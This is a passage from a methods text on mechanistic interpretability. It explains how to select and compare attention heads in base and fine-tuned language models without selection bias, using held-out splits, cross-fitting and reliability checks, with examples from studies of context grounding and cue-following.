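A different approach is to run the search independently in each model and check whether it returns the same heads. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, did this for context grounding, which means following the evidence in a prompt when it contradicts what the model has memorised. For example, if a model has memorised a country's capital and reads a passage naming a different city, answering with the city in the passage would be context grounding.

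They trained nine versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Five used variants of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning; three used supervised fine-tuning on example answers; and one used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In the starting model and six of the trained ones, they disabled each of the 336 heads in turn and kept the eight whose removal mattered most. The trained models' lists shared seven or eight heads with the starting model's. Two random lists of eight would share 0.2 heads on average, and the probability of their sharing seven or more is below one in a trillion. At 3 billion parameters, all the lists they compared were identical.

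This alone is weaker evidence than the probability suggests, because random lists are not a realistic comparison. Some heads matter for almost anything a model does, and Gupta and Gupta cite earlier work showing that even unrelated tasks can share many heads. They therefore ran the same search for a matched task in which the model had to recall a fact from memory. At either size, none of the eight heads on that list were on the context-grounding list.

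They also removed each list of heads and measured the damage on both tasks:

| Heads removed | Drop in logit difference, context task | Drop in logit difference, recall task |
|---|---|---|
| Context-grounding heads | 6.76 | 0.35 |
| Recall heads | 1.90 | 6.79 |

Removing the context-grounding heads reversed the model's preference on 84 percent of context items but under 1 percent of recall items, so the heads at the top of the context list are not just heads that the model needs for everything. The recall heads are less specialised, since removing them also moderately damages the context task. This is possibly because the context task sets the prompt against a memorised answer, so heads that retrieve memories play some part in it.

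This is good evidence that the heads a trained model relies on most are largely the ones that mattered before training. It does not show that nothing important changed, as the gains in the trained models make clear. The gain in this table is the change in how often the model gave the prompt's answer, out of the cases where it gave either that answer or the memorised one:

| Training | Gain in following the prompt | Top-eight heads shared with the starting model |
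|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewarding correct answers | +0.011 | 8 |
| GRPO, same reward, prompt stressing evidence | +0.036 | 8 |
| Supervised, no conflicting evidence | +0.025 | 7 |
| Supervised, mixed examples | +0.044 | 7 |
| Supervised, mostly conflicting evidence | +0.062 | 7 |
| DPO | +0.087 | 7 |

The overlap hardly varies, although DPO improved prompt-following eight times as much as the first kind of GRPO, which barely improved it. On the kind of data DPO trained on, the same rate rose from 0.586 to 0.964, again with seven heads shared.

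Overlap depends only on which heads are on each list. If tuning doubled the effect of all eight heads, the overlap would still be eight out of eight, the same as if nothing had changed. Overlap can also miss a small amount of installation. A trained list with seven old heads and one new one counts as near-total reuse, but the new head might be the strongest of the eight, or it might have been ninth in the starting model and moved up by chance. Heads close to the cutoff swap places easily, and the result depends on where the researcher puts the cutoff. A top-eight list would also miss new computation that tuning spreads across many weak heads, as well as changes in the layers' other components.

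Low overlap can also mislead, because two rankings of the same model's heads on different items will not agree perfectly. Five shared heads out of eight might be as many as the noise allows. A study can find this ceiling by splitting its items in half, ranking one model's heads on each half, and counting the heads that appear in both lists.

Gupta and colleagues searched whole attention layers separately in the base and aligned models of five pairs. They reset one layer at a time to its output on the uncued prompt and looked for the layer with the largest effect. Resetting the best layer removed an average of 51 percent of caving in the base models and 54 percent in the aligned ones, and it was the same layer in three of the five pairs. They call this comparison weak because it covers only five pairs and the intervals are wide. The base models also read plain text while the aligned ones read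 chat format. Even so, the averages aren't similar because of a selection that favoured either side, since the best layer was chosen separately for each model.

Gupta and Gupta use "base" for an instruction-tuned checkpoint. Earlier tuning could have installed the eight heads, so they limit their claim accordingly. Gupta and colleagues' base models are pretrained ones, so their layer comparison is relevant to whether pretraining supplied the mechanism.

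### Carrying heads forward from the starting model

Some of the best-known evidence for reuse comes from searches in the base model only. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, located the circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour) that base Llama-7B uses for entity tracking, such as remembering which box holds which object. They then tested the same circuit in models fine-tuned from Llama-7B and concluded that tuning had kept the mechanism and strengthened it. This method is a sound way to show that the tuned models still use the old circuit, but it would miss any head outside the circuit that came into use during tuning. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, a 2025 study of the circuit for indirect-object identification (working out who received something in a sentence), searched again after tuning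 and reported new components alongside the original ones. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, which came from testing only the original circuit.

A list of heads chosen on the base model can also go out of date during fine-tuning. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied opinion heads, followed circuits through supervised fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. At 20 points in each of ten passes through the data, they measured the effect of patching each connection between components. They defined the distance between two circuits as the sum of the absolute changes in those effects. Circuits changed throughout training, even on a task that the model already answered with over 85 percent accuracy, and attention components changed more than feed-forward layers (MLPs).

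They also tested whether the map of the starting model was useful for deciding where to train. Some researchers fine-tune only the components that a circuit search identifies and freeze the others, hoping to change one skill without harming the rest. On an arithmetic task, training 800 components chosen this way worked better than training everything, but not substantially better than training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. Accuracy was clearly higher when they fine-tuned the model normally, drew the map from the result, and then trained only those components in the starting model. Evidently, the components that matter can change during training.

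A base-model ranking can still be useful for testing claims about heads, because the experiment tested where training should act, not which heads carry a behaviour. The distance measure also adds up absolute changes, so noise counts as movement. Attention circuits were less reproducible than MLP circuits to begin with. When the team removed biology knowledge from a model by training all of its parameters, rankings from two random fifths of the data correlated at 0.78 for attention connections and 0.96 for MLPs. Some of the additional attention drift, 0.84 against 0.57 on their scale, may therefore be measurement error.

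The drift is also compatible with the stable lists that Gupta and Gupta found. Eight dominant heads can keep their places while hundreds of weaker connections shift, which changes a measure that adds up every connection but not a top-eight list. The training also differed. *Navigating by Old Maps* trained directly on each task while also training the model to keep its performance on another, and found that competition between the two objectives increased the drift.

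#### Lists fixed before training

If researchers fix the list of heads before any training run, noise in the trained model's scores cannot bias the choice. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) did this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, which studies training that teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. They started with the heads their earlier work had linked to cue-following and added three for Gemma-2-2B based on measurements of the original model, for a total of seven heads in Gemma and three in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained both models with four methods.

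All four methods reduced cue-following. To check whether the remaining errors still passed through the same heads, the researchers patched those heads in the trained models and counted the errors this corrected. Patching corrected between 60 and 91 percent of them, depending on the model and the method, much as it had in the original models. Patching random heads from the same layers corrected at most 12 percent. For Llama, the researchers had written down their prediction in advance. It required the trained models to reach at least 80 percent of the original model's correction rate, and all four methods met that requirement.

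This is fairly good evidence that training left the old route in use. But because the list of heads came from the original model, the test was biased towards finding reuse and could not have found a new route. It also could not show where training had changed the model. When the researchers copied blocks of layers from the trained models into the original, they found that two of the methods had made most of their changes in layers before the listed heads. Measuring only those heads would have shown little change and missed most of what training did.

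Heads chosen on one tuned model can also be tested on another. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples with no cues in them, and the resulting models began to cave in chat format. They then patched the eight heads they had found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had tuned separately from the same base. This reversed 54 to 73 percent of the new models' flips, while patching random heads reversed at most 3 percent. When they fine-tuned on 200 examples of code instead, patching the eight heads reversed 37 to 58 percent.

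The eight heads could not have been chosen to fit noise in the new models. Meta's training and the small fine-tuning run had little in common except the base model, so if each had installed its own heads, there would be no reason for the same ones to appear in both. The base model probably already had something in those heads that made them easy to use for this purpose. Other heads may account for the remaining 27 to 63 percent of flips, but finding them would require a search in the newly tuned models.

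### Choosing heads without using the behaviour

The researcher can avoid favouring either model by choosing heads by a property other than their effect on the behaviour. This is sometimes called label-free selection, because it requires no record of which items the model got wrong. Kriegeskorte's rule still applies, so if tuning did nothing, the property must be unrelated to the comparison. The property must also be related to the behaviour, or the search will return irrelevant heads.

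Induction heads show how hard it is to satisfy both conditions. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that came next, and copies it. To find such heads, Chen and colleagues generated 50 random tokens, repeated the sequence, and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that had followed the previous occurrence. They averaged over 30 sequences and also scored how strongly each head promoted the token it attended to. The test requires no questions, cues or answers, and researchers can run it the same way on the base and tuned models. Induction heads also seem suited to copying the letter that a user suggested.

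But seven heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed both tests, and none was among the ten opinion heads. Gupta and Gupta found something similar in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Only one of their eight context-grounding heads was among the ten strongest induction heads, and the two that mattered most for context grounding ranked 188th and 333rd out of 336. Choosing the strongest induction heads would have made the comparison unbiased but left out both of these heads.

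Attention to the cued letter has the opposite problem. Gupta and colleagues call a head a reader if, at the position where the answer begins, it usually attends most to the letter that the cue points to. In plain text, the strongest reader in each base model ranks first or second by this measure among all heads in a fixed range of layers. This ranking doesn't depend on selecting on flips, but it may not show that pretraining supplied the readers. The letter also appears among the answer options, and a head may attend to it because the model is already about to choose it. In that case, the measure partly reflects the answer, and a model that caves more will seem to have stronger readers. Gupta and colleagues use the measure only to describe the heads, and rely on interventions for their causal claims.

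Another option is to pick the heads whose weights changed most during training. This selects on change, so it favours "installed" for the same reason as ranking by gain. Weight change may also be a poor guide to behavioural change, even for whole models. Gupta and Gupta compared the two across ten trained models and found a correlation of 0.54, which was not significant with so few models. Total weight change also ranked two supervised controls above both DPO models. How far weights move depends on the training method and its settings as well as on what the model learned.

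Choosing heads on a *related* behaviour is a workable compromise. Gupta and colleagues studied four types of cue, including a user's suggestion and a fabricated earlier answer by the model. They left out one type at a time, chose heads using the other three, and tested them on the one left out. In the two models they tested, these heads reversed 60 to 98 percent of the flips for the left-out type. This method keeps noise in the flips for one cue type from affecting both the choice of heads and the result. It does not remove the bias from ranking on the tuned model, because the flips for all four cue types came from the same model. To compare with the base model, the researcher still has to search for heads there too.

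### Running the selection in both directions

The most informative approach is to choose a list of heads on each model and measure both lists in both models. This takes little more work than a careful one-way comparison, which already requires scoring every head in both models to estimate the correlation between the two sets of scores. It gives a ratio of tuned effect to base effect for each list, and the two ratios are biased in opposite directions.

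The running example shows why both are necessary. In the first row below, tuning only reshuffles effects, as before. In the second, it also makes the true effects 1.5 times as large. In the third, it reshuffles them and installs four heads that had no effect in the base model and have an effect of 0.40 afterwards. Each list has sixteen heads, measured on new items:

| What tuning did | Heads chosen on the tuned model, tuned/base | Heads chosen on the base model, tuned/base |
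|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled effects | 0.096/0.067 = 1.4 | 0.067/0.096 = 0.7 |
| Reshuffled and amplified them 1.5 times | 0.153/0.071 = 2.1 | 0.101/0.096 = 1.05 |
| Reshuffled them and installed four heads | 0.175/0.053 = 3.3 | 0.067/0.096 = 0.7 |

The first ratio is above 1 in every row, so on its own it cannot show that tuning amplified anything. The second is unaffected by the installed heads but rises when tuning amplifies the old ones. If a study reports ratios of 2.1 and 1.05, general amplification is a reasonable interpretation even though 1.05 is close to 1, because reshuffling alone would have given a second ratio of 0.7. If it reports 3.3 and 0.7, the increase is confined to heads that the base model did not rely on, and the researcher should examine those heads individually.

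For this reason, a pooled list is not a good substitute. Averaging over both lists gives a ratio of 1 when tuning only reshuffles the effects, about 1.5 in the amplified case and about 1.6 in the installed one. The pooled ratio can therefore show that something grew but make it hard to tell amplification from installation, so the report should keep the two lists separate.

Under this scheme, the early heads in Llama-3.1-8B are closest to the amplified row. The ratio is 2.3 for heads chosen on the instruct model, and the slope suggests a ratio of about 1.33 for heads chosen on the base model. Chen and colleagues do not report the second ratio directly, but they could calculate it from their existing scores.

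A study that reports both directions should give each list's average effect in each model, the number of heads, and the items used for ranking. It should also give the correlation between the two models' effects across all heads and the spread of those effects in each model. Readers can then work out what ratio of tuned-model to base-model average effect selection alone would produce. If the averages come from the ranking items and the spreads are equal, that ratio is 1 divided by the correlation for heads chosen on the tuned model, and the correlation itself for heads chosen on the base model. If the averages come from new items, readers should use the noise-corrected correlation instead. A scatter plot of each head's two scores, like the one Chen and colleagues present, helps show whether a high ratio comes from a general increase or from a few heads that went from nearly no effect to a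 large one.

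## Choosing heads on some test items and measuring on others

Choosing one list of heads on each model deals with the bias towards one model, but not with noise. Ranking the heads on some items and measuring them on others deals with noise, though a small mistake in the split can undo part of the benefit.

### The procedure in order

1. Before patching anything, write down the candidate layers, the score that will rank the heads, and k, the number of heads to keep.
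2. Group the items by their underlying question, and assign whole groups at random to a ranking part and a test part.
3. Score every candidate head on the ranking part.
4. Freeze the list by recording it before running anything on the test part.
5. Measure the listed heads once on the test part, in both models, and report the result.

Every choice left open is another way for noise to affect the result. A researcher who tries two ranking scores and three values of k gets six lists of heads. Reporting all six is fine, but reporting only the list that does best on the test part means the test part was also used to choose heads. A fixed rule, rather than a fixed number, can also determine how many heads to keep. For example, *Counting on Thinking* keeps the smallest set of heads that accounts for 90 percent of the attention to the relevant tokens.

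Grouping items by question before splitting them is the step researchers most often skip. If a study adds four types of cue to each question, an even random split will put some of a question's four items on each side about seven times out of eight. A question can have quirks, such as an unusually tempting wrong option, that raise a head's score under every cue. A head that ranks high because of such a quirk will then score well on the test items for the same reason.

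In the running example, ranking inflated the chosen heads' average effect from 0.096 to 0.12. Suppose half of the noise variance comes from quirks of the questions, and every question appears in both parts of the split. The average effect measured on the test part would then be 0.108, so a split that looked clean would remove only half of the inflation.

Counting items that share a question separately also makes results look more certain than they are. Gupta and colleagues placed eight ordinary exchanges before each question, either as chat turns or as the same text without chat roles. They compared the two formats on 41 items that the Llama-3.1-8B base model answered correctly in both when there was no cue. With the cue, the model's answers flipped on 19 items after the chat turns and on none after the plain text. Counting items gives a p-value of 0.000004, but the 41 items came from only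 11 questions, and counting questions gives 0.002, which still supports the conclusion but much less strongly.

The right unit for the split depends on what the items share. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how a model's answer to one yes/no question shifts its answer to another question about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is a game. Armstrong divided 120 such subjects into three groups of 40, split each group in half, chose layers and heads on one half and measured on the other. Armstrong also resampled whole subjects to compute the confidence intervals. But the same six questions recur for every subject in a category, so the test covers new subjects but not new questions.

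### Eight heads and a leaky split

Gupta and colleagues' search for cue-following heads shows both what a held-out test can establish and how items leak across a split. They took multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks and added four types of cue: a user's suggestion, a fabricated earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier example that gives the same question a wrong answer. In each tuned model they ranked the heads in a band of middle layers by the share of flips that patching each one reversed. For Llama-3.1-8B the band covered layers 10 to 22, or 416 heads, with 12 ranking items for each combination of cue type and benchmark. They then patched the top heads together on flips set aside for testing:

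| Tuned model | Flips reversed, top 8 heads | Flips reversed, top 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 percent of flips in the first three models. In Qwen-2.5-14B the effect seems to spread over more heads, although the researchers ranked that model's heads on two cue types and tested them on all four, which may also have lowered the figure. For a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, they reported that seven heads reversed 89 percent of the suggested-answer flips used for ranking and 80 percent of the held-out ones. Mild inflation would produce a gap of about this size, but the interval on the 89 percent runs from 81 to 96, so the gap could also be chance.

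Most of the strongest heads are what Gupta and colleagues call writers. Patching a writer reverses many flips, but its strongest attention usually falls somewhere other than the cued letter. Of the three readers they list for Llama, which do attend to the cued letter, only L18H28 is among the top eight heads. No single head is indispensable either. In four of the five models where they ablated heads one at a time, removing the best of 40 to 50 candidates lowered caving by at most one percentage point more than removing a random head.

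The split itself leaked in three ways, all of which the researchers disclose.

In Llama, two of the ten test flips for each combination of cue type and benchmark were also ranking flips. Even if the heads reversed all of these repeated flips, they must have reversed about 90 percent of the others to reach 92 percent overall, so the overlap could have raised the overall rate only slightly.

Some test flips shared a question with a ranking flip under another type of cue. The researchers do not say how many, so no similar limit is available. The same kind of overlap occurred in another of the study's experiments, where they deliberately tested a steering direction (a vector added to the model's activations) on items they had not used to compute it. Of the 120 test items, 45 still shared a question with one they had used.

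The researchers extended two layer ranges after seeing the rankings. They first scanned layers 8 to 20 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 13 to 29 in Gemma-2-9B, then added scans of layers 14 to 26 and 24 to 36, respectively. If they decided this without looking at the test flips, the recovery rates stand, because those flips played no part in choosing the final list of heads. But the added scans used only suggested-answer flips, so heads in the added layers qualified on one cue type. The extension also followed the tuned model's ranking, so a comparison that scanned the same layers in the base model could miss base-model heads outside them.

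None of this undermines the claim that the eight heads matter in the tuned models, because no plausible leak would raise 8 percent to 69 or 92. A leak would matter more in a comparison between two models, where the whole finding might be a difference of ten points.

The same study also used a clean split to compare two successive checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training). Gupta and colleagues divided suggested-answer items in half by question. They set the strength of an intervention on one half, using only attention and not answers, and measured behaviour on the other. This left 44 test items per model family, and only 24 to 26 of those were answered correctly by both checkpoints without the cue. A later version with 121 test questions had 57 and 54 such items.

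### Separate prompts for every decision

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), a benchmark for methods that use internal measurements to choose interventions, uses a separate set of prompts for each decision. In the copying task, a prompt lists pairs such as "A red, B blue, C green" and later repeats B, and the model should favour "blue" over the other two colours. A first version of the study required 95 percent accuracy from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The model reached 93 percent, so Erramilli stopped before looking at any head.

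The second version settled which prompts were eligible before the search began. The model had to prefer the right value by a fixed margin, and 2,612 of 3,072 new prompts passed. Erramilli took 1,536 of them in an order that did not depend on the model's scores and divided them among the different stages. The search then had four frozen steps:

1. Rank all 784 heads by how much more they attend to the right value than to the wrong ones.
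2. Ablate the top 32 one at a time, on different prompts.
3. Keep at most two heads per layer, ranked by the lower end of each head's confidence interval. This gave eight heads in six layers.
4. Test the eight together on 256 further prompts, against control heads from the same layers.

Removing the eight heads lowered the model's preference for the right value by 3.45 logits, compared with 0.17 for the controls. Ranking heads by the lower end of the interval is useful because it keeps those with large but noisy effects from rising to the top of the list.

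The attention screen excludes heads that matter but don't attend to the right value, so those heads are never ablated. Such a screen would exclude most of the writer heads that Gupta and colleagues found. The result is also limited to prompts on which the model already does well. On the unfiltered prompts, the model produced the right value as its next token only 24 percent of the time.

Erramilli recorded the plan in a private repository before seeing any outcomes, and says that this documents the order of events but is not an independent preregistration. Gupta and colleagues also logged their decision rules without external timestamps. A public timestamp takes almost no effort and would let readers check the order of events.

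### Getting more out of few items

When a model has only a few dozen flips, holding items out leaves few for ranking heads and few for measuring them. Cross-fitting partly solves this problem. The researcher ranks heads on half A and measures them on half B, then ranks on B and measures on A, and averages the two results. Every item is used for measurement, but never for a list of heads it helped to choose.

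*Counting on Thinking* uses this method to study where the relevant heads attend when a model answers which of two letters appeared more often in a conversation. The researchers grouped the conversations into even-numbered and odd-numbered blocks, ranked the heads in five recorded layers on each group, and measured the heads on each list using the other group. In one experiment, each group gave 15 heads for each Qwen model and 17 for each Gemma model. The researchers ranked heads by attention rather than by the effect of removing them, so the lists show which heads attend to the letters but not whether the answer depends on them.

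In the running example, 40 flips give a reliability of 0.8. Ranking on fewer of them picks somewhat weaker heads:

| Design, with 40 flips in all | Flips that rank each list | Flips tested | Average true effect of the 16 chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and measure on all 40 | 40 | none held out | 0.096, reported as 0.120 |
| One split in half | 20 | 20 | 0.088 |
| Cross-fitting, two halves | 20 | 40 | 0.088 |
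| Cross-fitting, five parts | 32 | 40 | 0.094 |

Cross-fitting needs extra runs only to patch the heads on each finished list jointly. The ranking needs none, because the researcher scores each head on each flip once, stores the individual scores, and averages over whichever flips a given list may use. The drawback is that cross-fitting produces several lists instead of one. It is sensible to name the heads that appear on all of them and to report the cross-fitted figure as the effect of the selection procedure, not of one particular set.

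#### Leaving out a type of cue

A stricter version holds out a whole kind of item. As described earlier, Gupta and colleagues ranked heads on three cue types and tested the top eight on the fourth. The individual results were:

| Cue type left out of the ranking | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 90% | 75% |
| Fabricated earlier answer | 98% | 60% |
| Irrelevant fact | 81% | 69% |
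| Wrong earlier example | 93% | 69% |

Random sets averaged 1 to 6 percent. This test rules out the possibility that the original list combined separate heads for each cue, such as two for suggestions and two for wrong examples. If it had, the ranking would have left out the heads for the missing cue and the result would have collapsed.

Leaving out one cue type at a time removes only a quarter of the ranking items, but each test is small. The researchers had 32 to 40 flips per cue type, so a figure of 60 percent could easily be 16 points too high or too low. They also do not report keeping the questions separate in this test, so the items with the left-out cue type may have used questions that had already helped to rank the heads.

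The eight heads transfer much less well to a different kind of task. When Gupta and colleagues asked open trivia questions with no answer letters, patching the multiple-choice heads reversed 16 percent of flips in Gemma-2-2B and 7 percent in Llama, compared with at most 7 and 5 percent for random sets of heads. They could not have found this limit by testing only on held-out multiple-choice items.

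#### Repeating the selection inside the resampling

Researchers usually compute a confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing items with replacement from the ones they have, recomputing the result, and repeating this a thousand times or more. If the list of heads stays fixed throughout, the interval describes the uncertainty about those heads. It doesn't account for how the list would have changed with other items.

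To include that uncertainty, the researcher has to rank the heads again in every round of resampling. Drawing questions before splitting them can put copies of the same question on both sides, which brings back the leak that the split was meant to prevent. Splitting by question first and then drawing within each part avoids this.

Repeating the selection takes no extra model runs if the result is an average of individual head effects. Joint patching needs extra runs because most rounds produce a new list of heads. A thousand lists on 40 test flips take up to 40,000 runs per model, about as many as the original scan of 1,024 heads. Repeating the selection also shows how often each head is chosen. A head chosen in 950 of 1,000 rounds deserves to be named in the paper, but one chosen in 300 does not, even if it was on the list from the full data.

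### Estimating reliability from split halves

A researcher can estimate the reliability of the head scores from the same stored data by splitting the ranking items in half by question, scoring every head on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores across heads. This correlation c is the reliability of scores from half the items. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2c/(1 + c), converts it to the reliability of the full set, so a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of 20 flips gives 0.8 for all 40. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate depend less on any one split. The base model needs a separate estimate because it may have fewer usable items.

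A single reliability figure can hide an unstable list. In the running example, with bell-curve effects and a correlation of 0.67 between the halves, the top-16 lists from each half would share only about four heads. A few dominant heads can also make reliability look respectable when the rest of the list is noise. Suppose that four of 1,024 heads have an effect of 0.40, the rest have none, and the noise on each half has a standard deviation of 0.02. The correlation between halves is 0.61 and the estimated reliability is 0.76, but chance alone fills places five to sixteen. Reporting how many heads the two lists share, alongside the correlation, would help reveal this instability.

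A reliable score also may not measure the right thing. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) reproduced a method meant to find heads behind socially biased answers. The method scores each head by how far its output points along a reference direction, separately for biased and fair answers, and keeps the heads that score high only for the biased ones. Split-half reliabilities were 0.950 and 0.959. When Alam shuffled the labels "biased" and "fair", reliability fell to about zero, so the agreement between halves was not just a general property of the heads. Any study of this kind could run the same check.

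The original method does not specify whether the reference direction should come from the model's final layer or from the same layer as the head. Alam tried both, and the two lists of ten heads had only two in common, even though the scores were almost free of noise. A researcher might make this choice without mentioning it, which is a good reason to fix the ranking score in advance and, where two versions are equally defensible, to report both.

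New items of the same kind could also have confirmed a wrong explanation in this study. The head scores had a correlation of −0.95 with answer length in Qwen-2.5-7B, and four further checks also indicated that the heads responded to length. Alam then asked the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length. Among the brief answers, length explained 1 percent of the variation in scores. Across all the prompts, the prompt given to the model explained 64 percent.

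### How much the list depends on the data

Rankings shift when researchers resample their data, as those in *Navigating by Old Maps* did, but the top of a list tends to stay the same. The top two heads in Llama and the top three in Gemma-2-9B were the same in all four of Gupta and colleagues' leave-one-out rankings, though they make no such claim for the lower places. A separate study of persuasion also gives some support for the top of the Llama list. Gupta and colleagues point out that their strongest writer, L17H24, has the same position as the main head that study found in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an earlier model in the family.

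The heads' contributions can depend as much on the context around the test items as on the items themselves. In one of the 22 models Armstrong tested, changing only the system prompt (the instructions that open a conversation) reversed the sign of those contributions. The ten highest-scoring heads accounted for the whole effect in the base models and the three smallest tuned ones, but only 28 to 40 percent of it in models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. A fixed k of ten would therefore make the larger models appear to lack the mechanism, when it is only spread across more heads.

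Testing on held-out items also cannot show whether another training run would have given the same result. Two runs that differ only in their random seed or in the training examples drawn produce different models, so a claim about what a kind of tuning does needs several runs. The assistant-tuning experiment from the previous section had three, each trained on a different random draw of 200 ordinary examples. Patching the same eight heads reversed 54, 69 and 73 percent of the flips in the three models.

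With 147 to 184 flips per model, the gap between 54% and 73% is more than three times its standard error. Noise in the items is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the standard error is somewhat too small because some flips share questions. In all three runs, the heads account for most of the caving, but someone who had trained only one model could have reported "about half" or "nearly three quarters" with equal confidence. The test questions included those used to rank the heads, so these results are better evidence about new models than about new questions.

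### What held-out items cannot repair

A perfect split removes the bias that comes from noise but leaves the bias that comes from choosing heads on only one model. *Counting on Thinking* has a similar problem within a single model. The researchers ranked heads on trials where the model reasoned before answering, then used the same heads to compare those trials with direct answers. Cross-fitting kept the ranking and test conversations separate, but the choice of heads still favoured the reasoning trials. The study compares where the heads attend, not how strongly, which probably limits the bias.

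The model used to choose a head can reverse a result. Gupta and colleagues studied 15 checkpoints of five models and, in each checkpoint, chose the head that attended most to the cue. The share of items on which that head attended mainly to the cued letter had a correlation of 0.96 with the checkpoint's caving. When they chose the head once, on the pretrained base model, and kept it for the later checkpoints, the correlation was −0.47. The second correlation covers only ten checkpoints, and the first owes most of its size to the gap between base and tuned models, since the correlation is 0.58 across the ten tuned checkpoints alone. Even so, no amount of extra test data would remove the difference, because the heads were chosen on different models.

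A split also does not help if all the items come from one model's mistakes. For their weight-copying test on Gemma-2-2B, Gupta and colleagues used the items on which the tuned model had flipped its answer, so its caving rate started at 100 percent and would be 100 percent in either half of a split. They used the same items to test a base model that they had fine-tuned on 200 examples, and it answered only 29 percent of them correctly without the cue.

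## Comparing the two models on the same items and in the same format

The earlier example with 100 questions showed that counting only the tuned model's flips can make two equally misled models look different. A larger case shows how much depends on the choice of items. Suppose a base model and its tuned version both answer the same 1,000 questions correctly without a cue. When the cue appears, each model gives in on 300 of them, and 150 of those questions are the same. Their caving rates then depend on which questions the researcher counts:

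| Questions counted | Number | Tuned model caves | Base model caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | 30% | 30% |
| The tuned model's flips | 300 | 100% | 50% |
| The base model's flips | 300 | 50% | 100% |
| Flips of either model | 450 | 67% | 67% |

Tuning seems to have doubled the caving rate if we look at the tuned model's flips, but halved it if we look at the base model's. The less the two sets overlap, the larger the bias. If they were unrelated, the base model would cave on only 30 percent of the tuned model's flips.

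This bias also affects estimates of how important the heads are. Suppose the same eight heads carry the cue in both models, and patching them reverses 80 percent of each model's flips. If the tuned model flips on 300 items and the base model flips on 150 of those, patching corrects 240 answers in the tuned model and 120 in the base model. Counting corrected answers would make the heads look twice as important after tuning, but dividing by each model's number of flips on those 300 items gives 80 percent for both.

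The distortion is sometimes small. Gupta and colleagues used two sets of items to measure how placing eight ordinary exchanges before each question affected the Llama-3.1-8B base model. On items that had flipped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of cued prompts that the base model answered with the cued option rose from 22 to 69 percent. On items listed before they ran any model, it rose from 23 to 62 percent. Both figures in each pair come from the same base model, which keeps the distortion small. A comparison between the base model and the model whose flips were used to select the items would be distorted more.

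### Which items to keep

There are four reasonable alternatives to using one model's flips:

| Items | What the choice favours | How many it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| All items, whether or not the models know the answer | Neither model, if the researcher subtracts answers that matched the cue before it appeared | All of them |
| Items both models answer correctly without the cue | Neither by rule, though weakly held answers can make one model look easier to mislead | Few, if either model often fails |
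| Flips of either model | Neither, but both caving rates look higher than they are | Every flip of both models |
| A list fixed before running any model | Neither | All of them, until the researcher filters the list |

Using all items avoids selection but includes questions that a model cannot answer. A model that doesn't know the answer may pick the cued option by chance, so the share of cued prompts answered with the cued option overstates the cue's effect. Gupta and colleagues also report susceptibility, which is how much the cue raises the probability of the cued option. This measure doesn't require filtering for correct answers and captures shifts too small to change the answer.

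Caving is usually measured on items that both models answer correctly without the cue, which treats the models alike. But some correct answers are lucky guesses. On a test with four options, a model that scores 48 percent might know 31 percent of the answers and guess another 17 percent correctly. Guessed answers are easy to flip, so the model with more of them will tend to cave more. Requiring both models to be correct removes some of these guesses but not all.

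Pooling the questions on which either model flipped preserves the ratio of their caving rates. If the tuned model gives in on 300 questions and the base model on 100, any list that contains all those questions gives a ratio of 3. Both rates rise, because the pool leaves out questions on which neither model flipped. Building the pool requires running both models on the full list, so the researcher can also report the full-list rates without any further runs. The pool is more useful for patching, where questions on which neither model flipped add little.

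A list fixed in advance can be combined with any of these rules, and it prevents the researcher from adjusting the questions after seeing which model does better on them. The list's contents are still worth checking. In 24 percent of the suggested-answer items that Gupta and colleagues loaded, their software had stripped out the cue, leaving two identical prompts. They excluded these items from caving rates and susceptibility because a model cannot cave to a missing cue.

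A continuous measure such as the logit difference makes it easier to choose items for comparing heads, because every item on a common list contributes to a head's score in both models, whether or not either model flips on it. The researcher should average the changes across items before dividing, because the cue may barely move one of the models on some items.

### Fixing the denominator before the intervention

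The set of usable items can also change during an experiment. If ablating L17H3 makes a model fail some questions even without a cue, those questions are dropped when the set the model "knows" is recomputed after the ablation. The caving rate is then measured on a different, probably easier, set.

Gupta and Gupta faced a version of this problem in their study of context grounding. They tested the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model on 4,000 facts, kept the 1,089 it could answer from memory, and used that list for every trained version. Their rate of following the prompt excludes responses that gave neither the prompt's answer nor the memorised one.

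A rate that leaves out the "neither" answers can hide an effect. In an invented example, a model is tested on 100 known facts and gives the prompt's answer 60 times, the memorised answer 20 times and neither 20 times, so its rate of following the prompt is 60/80, or 75 percent. After an intervention the counts are 39, 13 and 48. The rate is 39/52, which is still 75 percent, although the model follows the prompt on 21 fewer questions.

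Gupta and Gupta subtracted from the activations a direction that they had linked to following the prompt. In the model trained with DPO, 41 percent of answers then followed neither source, compared with 27 percent when they subtracted a random direction of the same size. Correcting the denominator changed one estimate of the effect from −4.0 to −16.2 percentage points and removed a false bump from the curve relating the strength of an intervention to its effect.

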